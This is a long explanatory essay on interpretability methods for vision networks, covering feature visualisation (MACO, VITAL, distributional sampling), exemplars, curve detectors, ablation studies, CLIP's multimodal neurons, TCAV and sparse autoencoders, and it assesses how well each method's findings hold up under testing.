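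*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses probability to explain why both kinds of picture can be unrepresentative. Maximising activation minus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution that gives higher probability to images with high activation and a low penalty. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be quite unlike a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has about 60. Similarly, a feature visualisation may combine everything the unit favours in an extreme way that never occurs in a photograph.

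Exemplars have a different bias. If researchers keep every photograph above a high activation threshold, most will lie just above it, because stronger activations are rarer. A small change to the threshold can then replace many of the photographs and lead researchers to label the unit differently. If they keep only the top few, they may get unusual prototypes. The paper proposes sampling images from across a distribution instead, one of several recent attempts to improve on maximisation.

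### Random inputs instead of extreme ones

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that explaining completely black-box systems "may sometimes be more than we can hope for". Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, because the theorems assume that a researcher knows only a unit's extremes. Researchers with access to a network can also run ordinary inputs through it. Ten random values of x between 0 and 1 would almost certainly distinguish x¹⁰ from 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰.

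Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved guarantees for this approach. They treat labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches people's labels. The mathematics used to predict how well a trained model will do on new data can therefore be used to predict how well a label will fit the unit on new inputs.

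Suppose a researcher tests candidate labels on n randomly chosen images and records how often each label agrees with whether the unit fires. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured agreement of every candidate lies within

r = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where K is the number of candidates. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. The researcher can be 95% confident that all 1,000 measurements are correct to within 2.3 percentage points, and that the label with the highest score is at most 4.6 points worse than the best one on the list. The error shrinks as the sample grows, and the result requires no assumptions about what kind of function the unit computes.

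This guarantee is possible because it meets a weaker standard than the one in the theorems. It covers only average agreement on inputs from the same source as the sample, so a label could still fail badly on a particular image or a new kind of image. The best label on the list may also describe the unit poorly.

Labels for rare concepts are harder to check. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a label can agree with the unit 99.9% of the time even if the unit never fires, so the researcher also needs to know the hit rate, meaning how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Only about ten of the 10,000 images contain the concept, and with ten images the same formula gives an error of up to 43 percentage points for a single label. Reducing that to ten points would take about 184,000 randomly chosen images. Exemplars and visualisations help researchers find images of rare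 concepts quickly, but measuring how well a label fits still requires a random sample.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods. For Olah and colleagues' supposed fur detector, that means using the synthetic images to guess what the unit detects, then testing the guess on a random sample of photographs.

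## Can feature visualisation be repaired?

Feature visualisation has two separate faults. Its images don't look like photographs, and even the input that truly maximises a unit's activation reveals little about how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. Most attempted repairs address the first fault by restricting the search to more natural images.

The basic objective, a(x) − R(x), rewards activation and penalises unnatural images. A stronger restriction, or prior, makes the result easier to read, but it may also add content that the unit doesn't require. Suppose a unit responds only to a dog's eye. If the search can produce only complete, realistic dogs, it will return a dog, and people will reasonably conclude that the unit detects dogs.

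### Learned generators

The strongest early prior was a second network, the generator G used in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). G learned to rebuild photographs from the activations they caused in an image classifier. The search then finds the input code y that maximises the neuron's activation, a(G(y)). Nguyen and colleagues reported that the images "look almost real" and that the same generator worked well on new datasets and "somewhat well" on other architectures.

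They also asked whether such images reflect the neurons' responses or the prior, which you can't tell from how realistic the images look. Realistic images don't make hidden units easy to name either, as Gale and colleagues found in a test with a learned prior.

### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted a prior that didn't depend on a second network. Like Olah and colleagues, they built images from coarse and fine waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The older method adjusts both, which on a vision transformer produced images with far more fine detail than photographs contain.

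MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, fixes each magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

Here r is the list of average magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The search maximises the average activation over random changes τ, which crop the image and add noise, and it has no penalty R(x) to tune.

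This prior is much weaker than the one a generator imposes. Natural magnitudes with random phases give a formless texture, so any recognisable object must come from the search. But the prior could still exclude informative images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on, including features it shouldn't rely on, may require a mixture of waves that photographs don't have.

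In their measurements, removing the random crops and noise made MACO's images activate the chosen output units of one transformer more than twice as strongly (11.7 instead of 5.1), but also made them look less like photographs.

### Does MACO help people predict?

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on people with a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task, which shows two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174 for the analysis. One group saw visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' recipe. Two groups saw MACO visualisations, one with and one without a mask that makes unimportant regions transparent. A control group saw no visualisations.

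In a pilot study, the control group was right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

They compared the groups by their odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The last column of the table converts these odds into accuracy for an imaginary person who would score 60% without any images.

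| Images shown | Odds compared with no images | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' recipe | 1.3 times (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 times | 79% |

Both MACO groups also did significantly better than the group that saw the older images. The difference between the two MACO groups was not significant.

This is good evidence that MACO's images are easier to use, but the experiment covered only output units, for 19 classes such as peacock, broccoli and obelisk. An image that only let people recognise the broccoli unit as the broccoli unit would help them a great deal, but hidden units have no class names to recognise. The study also had no group that saw exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO's images help people as much as exemplars do.

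Fel and colleagues found that, in the networks' intermediate layers, MACO's images were closer than the older ones to photographs of the same class, though they didn't run the layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues had designed. Other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the networks involved, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method.

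Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) later got much worse results from MACO in *VITAL*. When they ran it on a ResNet50, the same network assigned only 29% of the images to the intended class. They used different networks and settings, so MACO's success may depend heavily on such choices. They also made images for 90 hidden units and compared each unit's response to them with its response to its top 50 photographs. A MACO image produced the higher activation only about a quarter of the time, so the search had plainly often failed to find the input that activates a unit most.

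### VITAL: imitating the exemplars

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, starts with about 50 reference images and searches for a new image that produces similar activations in the network's layers, rather than one that maximises the unit's activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most. For an output unit, they are random training photographs of its class.

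For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations from all positions in the new image, does the same for the references, and calculates the average squared difference between the sorted lists. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in the references. A new image that repeats the pattern that most activates the channel everywhere might give 5, 5, 5 and 5. The differences are 0, 4, 5 and 5, so the penalty is (0 + 16 + 25 + 25)/4 = 16.5. Ordinary maximisation favours such repetition, which is one reason its images often contain the same motif many times. But sorting discards the positions, and VITAL's images sometimes have parts in the wrong places.

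Imitating exemplars brings back the problem that synthetic images were meant to solve, because the exemplars may all contain grass even if the unit responds only to animals' faces. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, so the result depends on that estimate being right.

For output units, the main version of VITAL leaves out this weighting. The references are then chosen by class label and the comparison uses only earlier layers, so the output unit does not affect its own picture. When Görgün and colleagues applied the weighting to the output unit for agaric, a kind of mushroom, they concluded that the network relied only on the cap and its colour. They describe the choice of whether to use the weighting as a trade-off between images that people can easily interpret and images that are faithful to the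 network's reasoning.

Another of their experiments shows how much the references contribute. They mixed photographs from other classes into the reference set, then used CLIP, a separate model, to classify each finished image.

| Photographs from other classes | CLIP names the right class | The visualised network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 99.8% |
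| 20 | 47.3% | 99.9% |

The visualised network stayed the same and still recognised nearly every image, but the images became harder for another model to recognise. Part of what the images show therefore comes from the choice of references.

VITAL's images scored far better than MACO's on standard measures of realism, though those measures assess much the same similarity that VITAL optimises. In a study of 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately. For hidden units, participants rated how well each image matched photographs that strongly activate the unit, which is again close to what VITAL optimises.

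A second study, with 42 people, used the occlusion task.

| Method | Right answers, output units | Right answers, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion (classes only) | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah and colleagues' recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These differences are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for output units and 126 for hidden units, which would put VITAL ahead of MACO by three answers on output units and eight on hidden units. Görgün and colleagues tested only four output units and nine hidden ones, and they report no control group that saw no images. Fel and colleagues' control group scored 83% in the pilot, so much of this accuracy may not have come from the images. Görgün and colleagues compared their images with photographs in the network's last hidden layer, but not layer by layer. A high score on a layer-by-layer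 comparison would mean little, because VITAL optimises its images to produce activations similar to those of photographs.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Most newer methods still search for a single image that maximises activation. Flovik visualises learned features with much the same penalties that earlier researchers used for units. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) adjusts the full set of waves that make up an image, and produces one image per unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features inside image-generating models. It starts from an image that the model made while the feature was artificially strengthened, then searches for a single maximum. *Feature Accentuation* gets more variety by finding a separate result for each starting photograph, but each search still tries to increase the activation.

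VITAL can make several images for one unit by first sorting the references into clusters. For a ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, it produced a separate picture of each. But the references for a hidden unit all come from the top of its activation range, so making more pictures doesn't show what activates it weakly.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes replacing the single image with a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images. The method looks for a new distribution q that makes

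KL(q‖p) as small as possible, subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m.

The second part requires the average activation of images drawn from q to be at least m. The first part measures how far q has moved from natural images. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βa(x)) / Z

The formula multiplies each image's probability among natural images by a factor that grows with the unit's activation, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. A higher target m requires a larger β.

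For example, suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. With β = 2.3, each extra point of activation multiplies an image's relative probability by about ten. The three shares become 32%, 32% and 36%, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to about 1.04. Weakly activating images stay in the sample, whereas a search for the maximum would keep only the third group.

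In principle, this avoids the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved for extremes. Knowing p and q completely would be enough to work out the activation for every image, up to a scale and a constant, because log(q(x)/p(x)) = βa(x) − log Z. For example, the units x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ share the same best input and the same worst input. If natural inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 5, about 11% of samples for the first unit fall below 0.5, compared with 38% for the second, so a modest number of samples would distinguish them.

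The practical version falls well short of this. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with noise and removing a little at each step. Each time, the method estimates the finished image, calculates how to raise the unit's activation on that estimate, and nudges the image in that direction. The nudge is an approximation, because exact sampling would need a correction that nobody can calculate in general.

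The tests also covered only activations near the top of each feature's range. For 100 learned features in DINOv3, the researchers tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four strongest photographs, then showed raters four images per feature. Four images at that level reveal little about a feature's weaker responses. In an example with varied activation levels, one feature's low-activation samples showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball, while its high-activation samples consistently showed a tennis ball.

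Raters scored how clearly each set of images shared a concept, from 1 to 4. The four human raters gave the new method an average of 2.88 and MACO 2.02. (The paper's own averages, 2.92 and 1.92, match only the first three raters.) The raters differed widely. One gave the new method an average of 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. Two AI models also scored the new method higher. But the images could clearly share a concept other than the one the feature represents, and the paper reports no test of whether people could predict a feature's responses and no layer-by-layer comparison with photographs.

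The most revealing experiment replaced the diffusion model that served as the prior with one trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another barely changed, but the method still beat MACO on both. Such measures evidently can't be used to detect when a prior is supplying the wrong content.

Even a perfect sampler with a perfect prior would not show whether a unit responds to an object or to something that usually appears with it. The formula reweights images only by their activation, so two images with the same activation keep the relative frequency they had under the prior. If a unit responds to birds, and most natural images of birds include a branch, most of the samples will include one too. Olah and colleagues had wanted synthetic images because they could leave out things like the branch. To find out whether the branch matters, a researcher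 would still have to remove it from some of the images and measure the unit's activation again.

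## Which findings from these methods have held up under independent tests?

A picture of the input that most strongly activates a unit can seem to confirm a label that is wrong, so researchers should test the label with a prediction that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue for this standard, which they take from Karl Popper, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Their cautionary example is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. Many methods for making these maps gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones.

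Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a vague claim step by step, using units that are selective for a feature.

| Strength | Claim | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective units are the foundation of how networks function. | "Foundation" is too vague to test. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective units. | Selective units could exist without being important. |
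| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective units should lower accuracy. | An experiment could prove this wrong. |
| Strong | Ablating units selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the units' selectivity. If combinations of units matter more, removing a curve direction spread over several units should do more damage. | This predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be, and it names a rival explanation. |

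Showing that a unit responds most strongly to a striking input is among the weakest kinds of evidence, because it proves only that such an input exists.

### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, picked a modest claim and tested it unusually thoroughly. InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) learned only to classify photographs, but they argued that ten units in one of its early layers detect curves, each at its own preferred angle. They divided this into four claims:

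- **Causality:** the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that often accompanies curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** they have no second, unrelated function.
- **Family:** together they cover every angle.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the search for producing varied images. The images that most activated each unit would have been less clear on their own, because many of those for one unit, 3b:379, showed clocks.

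Cammarata then sampled images from that unit's full activation range and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves facing a very different way. So this unit's weaker responses mostly came from weaker versions of its best input, unlike those of the ResNet-50 channel that responded to snowmobiles and, more weakly, to dogs.

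Photographs seldom contain clean curves, so the researchers also drew their own, varying the angle and the curvature. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour made little difference. Corners had a weaker effect than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners off. This counts against the rival idea that the units respond to any shape with edges at the right angle.

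Cammarata and colleagues tested whether the ten curve-detecting units form a family by measuring how each unit's activation changed as an image rotated. The activation rose and fell smoothly around the unit's preferred angle, and as one unit's response faded, another's usually grew. But the ten units left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. They explain these gaps partly by pointing to other units that respond to curves at two different angles. Researchers have since found a learned feature that fills one of the gaps.

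The evidence is weakest for how the unit usually behaves. Unit 3b:379 was active in 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to activate it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this partly to labelling errors, so they did not report a hit rate. They instead calculated how much of the unit's total activation came from each kind of image, and found that curves and imperfect curves contributed 55%. By this measure, 90 images with an activation of 1 contribute as much as three images with an activation of 30.

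The other 45% came from images labelled as something else. When the researchers visualised which earlier units had caused the activation, many of these images turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. This explanation is reasonable, but only one person labelled the images, and a second person working independently could have checked it. The units were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

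The most demanding test was to rebuild a network's curve detectors by hand. Researchers inspected the weights to work out how successive layers combine edges into lines and small curves, and then combine those into larger curves. They then wrote new weights to carry out the same steps. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units across five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade detectors responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and angles.

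A handmade replacement based on a mistaken account of the weights would probably fail this test, because it would respond to the wrong things. But the replacement did not handle colours and textures as well as the original did, so it reproduces the basic mechanism but not its generality.

One group of researchers ran all these experiments. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) provide outside support in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They had already found that a network trained to classify images responds to shapes similarly to neurons in V4, a region of the monkey visual cortex. The methods also worked on another kind of unit in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond when one side of an area has fine detail and the other does not, and also uses artificial images to check them.

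None of the four claims is about whether the network needs its curve detectors. Testing Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis would require ablating these detectors and measuring accuracy on round objects. Olah's talk reports one ablation result for a different unit, which detects right-facing animal heads and necks. Removing it caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Switching units off and on

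Ablation was the main method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used a later version of Network Dissection to label units in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They then removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512, and measured how well the network could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others.

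| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern appeared in the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units using training images and measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so the result doesn't come from choosing units that happened to matter for the test images.

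This extends Zhou and colleagues' finding that each class depends on a small group of units. It tests the labels less directly, because the researchers chose units by the damage they caused and looked at the labels afterwards. The labels made sense, since the four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that were important to many classes also matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none. Morcos and colleagues could not have seen this relationship by measuring selectivity for whole classes, because a snow unit may help identify several kinds of scene without being very selective for any of them.

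One of the labels also passed a test on new data. Unit 150 seemed to detect aeroplanes, although the training labels did not include them. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on the unit's activation separated the two aeroplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on everything else). That is far better than chance, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so most photographs above the threshold would probably show something else, as with AlexNet's Monarch unit.

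The most convincing experiments used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a church. Its units act before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" might help to draw trees but can't be detecting them. The researchers chose the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees in finished pictures, then switched them off. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

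This time the labels were assigned before the test, and they predicted both what would disappear and what would stay. Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier version of this work as a good example of a causal test.

Switching units on also worked, within limits. When the researchers forced 20 door units to a high activation, doors appeared on buildings in a size and style that suited the scene, but it was almost impossible to add a door to the sky or a tree. The effect of these units therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that position, which the label "door unit" leaves out. A unit's label can also leave out that other units do the same job. One unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive.

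### One concept in photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, the model trained on images with captions, has units that respond to a concept in several forms. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe many of them in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. A "Spider-Man" unit responds to photographs of someone in the costume, drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared these units to the human neuron that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her written name.

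"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" checked some labels across the full range of activation, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. For one unit that seemed to respond to Donald Trump, the researchers sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that raised its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Photographs of his associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it less strongly.

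Another unit responded most strongly to the flags and names of African countries, but its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Labelling the unit from its strongest examples alone would have left out this response to ethnicity, which would matter to anyone checking the model for bias.

If units respond to written words as well as objects, adding words to a photograph should mislead the model. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by placing the same text at eight positions in each, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attempt as successful when a classifier built on CLIP's units changed its answer to the intended class.

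| Text added | Intended class | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | inspecting units |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | trying out class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | inspecting units |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | inspecting units |

According to the paper's list of contributions, a researcher proposed these attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, so the original idea did not come from the units. Trying out class names also produced effective attacks. The units were useful for choosing less obvious text. It would be hard to guess that "$$$" could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, but OpenAI had found a finance unit that responded to both piggy banks and that string.

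Critics objected that a photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on it contains both an apple and the word, while CLIP has to choose one answer. CLIP made far fewer of these errors when it could choose between more carefully worded captions. The attacks therefore confirm that text strongly affects CLIP's answers, but they don't prove that it confuses the word with the object. An outside researcher also confirmed the effect of text by writing the correct class on every CIFAR-10 test image, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

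Adding text changes many units at once, so the attacks can't show which of them is responsible. Goh and colleagues tested single units more directly in their work on emotions. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the unit they had linked most closely to an emotion, and confirmed that the image became a better match for the word for that emotion. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later found multimodal units in a different kind of model and showed that changing their activations could remove concepts from the model's captions.

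### Optimised images in living brains

Researchers can also use feature visualisation to make predictions about brains. In an artificial network, an optimised image is expected to activate its unit strongly, because the search measures that activation at every step. But if researchers optimise the image on a model of the brain and then show it to an animal, the real neuron may not respond, because the search might only have exploited a quirk of the model.

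In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network to generate images meant to control activity in area V4 of monkeys' visual cortex. The images predictably raised activity at chosen recording sites above naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also partly control the activity of whole groups of sites independently, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

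Neuroscientists working with mice carried out a similar experiment the same year:

1. They showed each of five mice about 5,000 photographs while recording more than 2,000 neurons in the first area of the visual cortex.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict every neuron's response, then used gradient ascent to build the best image for each of 150 neurons per mouse.
3. On the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons, with brightness and contrast matched to those of the comparison images.

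In one mouse, 131 of the 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best striped pattern, the textbook stimulus for these neurons. The difference was statistically significant for 93 neurons, and significant in the opposite direction for two. The optimised image also produced a stronger response than the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same region, in 114 neurons. That difference was significant for 52 neurons, and significant in the opposite direction for 11.

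These results are strong because the predictions were about real neurons, which could easily have responded differently. But the researchers chose neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted well, so the success rate would probably be lower for randomly chosen neurons.

The experiment also shows how unusual a neuron's best input can be. On average, only 1.6% of photographs produced more than half the response the model predicted for the optimised image. A single image also doesn't show everything a neuron responds to. In the 2019 experiment, different starting points led to much the same image, which suggested that the neurons had narrow preferences. But a later search for varied images found that many neurons in the same area still responded when a pattern's light and dark parts shifted within a small region.

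In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys images from a generator and recorded how strongly neurons in the inferotemporal cortex responded. A genetic algorithm then kept and recombined the images that drew the strongest responses, so the method did not need a model of the brain. The evolved images activated the neurons more than large numbers of photographs did.

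Ponce and colleagues also found that neurons tended to respond more strongly to new images that more closely resembled their evolved images. This is some of the best evidence for Erhan and colleagues' hope that the input a unit responds to most strongly would be a good first guide to its behaviour. The finding doesn't conflict with the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, because real neurons may respond more predictably than their counterexamples do.

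### How far do these cases speak for other units?

The strongest support for the labels came from tests that used something the researchers had not relied on to choose them. Cammarata and colleagues drew new curves, Bau and colleagues removed units they had already matched to trees, and the neuroscientists moved from a model to a living animal. Most cases also involved an intervention, and the work on curves and CLIP combined several methods and examined weak activations as well as strong ones. Far more labels rest only on a set of exemplars and a synthetic image.

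Cammarata and colleagues think these methods are usually enough to identify a unit's main function. They say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that months of further work mostly added detail. But they had chosen curves partly because a curve detector is only a small step from the edge detectors that most researchers already accept, so their correct first impression is weak evidence about harder cases. For example, when Gale and colleagues searched for bus detectors in GoogLeNet, they found a unit whose overlap score pointed to buses but whose top 100 images included none.

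The results of broader surveys are more mixed. Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. These figures also depend on the researchers' own judgement, and most of the units were never tested in the way the curve detectors were.

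*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal methods meet Leavitt and Morcos's criteria better than intuition-based methods do, but that the hypotheses they produce are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It recommends a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. The tree units come close to meeting these requirements, since anyone can repeat the ablation and count the tree pixels.

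Even a perfect set of labels for individual units could leave out much of what a network has learned. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood. OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco unit but didn't find one, and they couldn't explain the ability as a combination of units for ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspect that the model stores the information as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated form.

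## Do learned features make better parts than neurons?

If a network spreads a concept over many units, as CLIP seems to do with San Francisco, researchers need to find the weighted combination of units, or direction, that represents it. They can fit a direction to labelled examples of the concept, or train a second model to find directions and then work out what each one means.

### Fitting a direction to a known concept

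In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) extended Network Dissection from single units to combinations of units, mainly in AlexNet. For each concept, they learned one weight for every unit in a layer. A unit fires at a position in the image if its activation there passes Network Dissection's threshold. The combination marks the position if the weights of the firing units add up to more than zero. For example, if three units have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5 for "dog", the combination marks a dog where only the first and third fire (a sum of 0.5), but not where only the second and third fire (−0.5).

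For 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth, the combination overlapped with the concept on held-out images at least as well as the best single unit. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects. Combinations should do at least as well, since they include single units, so the number of units they needed is more informative. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, locating parts and materials took about 8 units, objects 16 and colours 128. In many photographs of dogs, the best single unit for "dog" marked no part of the dog, often because it didn't fire strongly anywhere.

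This is good evidence that single units only partly detect the things people name, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses a "horse" direction. One AlexNet unit seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, including sheep, horses and cows. A classifier could recognise horses by combining that unit with others for heads and legs, and the separate units would still describe how the network works better than the combined direction would.

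A direction may also have no effect on the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a test for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors):

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. In some experiments, 30 examples were enough.
2. Record a layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary that the classifier draws.
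3. For a photograph of a zebra, calculate how the network's "zebra" output, h, would change if the layer's activations moved slightly along v. This sensitivity is S = ∇h·v, where ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

With two units, where v = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇h = (2, −1), the sensitivity S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would make "zebra" more likely. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept that barely affects the output can still score 1.

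The classifier will produce a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the score can still have a large variance because each sensitivity is counted only as positive or negative, and in some cases this variance never disappears.

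Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for classifying zebras, and red for classifying fire engines. They also used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. A fitted direction can represent whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. Exemplars have the same problem when birds appear with branches.

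### Letting a second model find the directions

Fitted directions can only answer questions that somebody thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which works like this:

1. **Collect activations.** Run a large amount of text through the language model and record one layer's activations for each token, as a list x.
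2. **Encode.** Calculate an activation for every feature in a large dictionary, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Each feature has its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ, and there are usually many more features than units.
3. **Decode.** Rebuild the original list as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
4. **Score the result.** The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The left-hand part is the reconstruction error. The right-hand part charges for every active feature, and λ sets the price.
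5. **Train.** Adjust all the weights to lower the average loss.

If the learned directions are meaningful, it is because training penalises active features. In the layer that stores fur, wheels and lettering in two units, A and B, an image of fur gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary containing only the two units' own directions can rebuild these activations perfectly, but its feature activations add up to 1.37. A dictionary with a fur direction rebuilds them with a single activation of 1, which gives a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours the fur direction, even though the autoencoder is given no label for fur.

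The method can fail in the same example when an image has both fur and wheels. Using the features' own directions as weights gives each feature an activation of 0.5, so the decoder reconstructs neuron activations of 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. Setting both feature activations to 1 would reconstruct them exactly, but one weighted sum followed by a ReLU doesn't produce those values.

Many newer versions drop the charge and simply keep the k largest feature activations, setting the rest to zero.

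### What the features look like

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features and examined a few of these much as Cammarata and colleagues had examined curve detectors.

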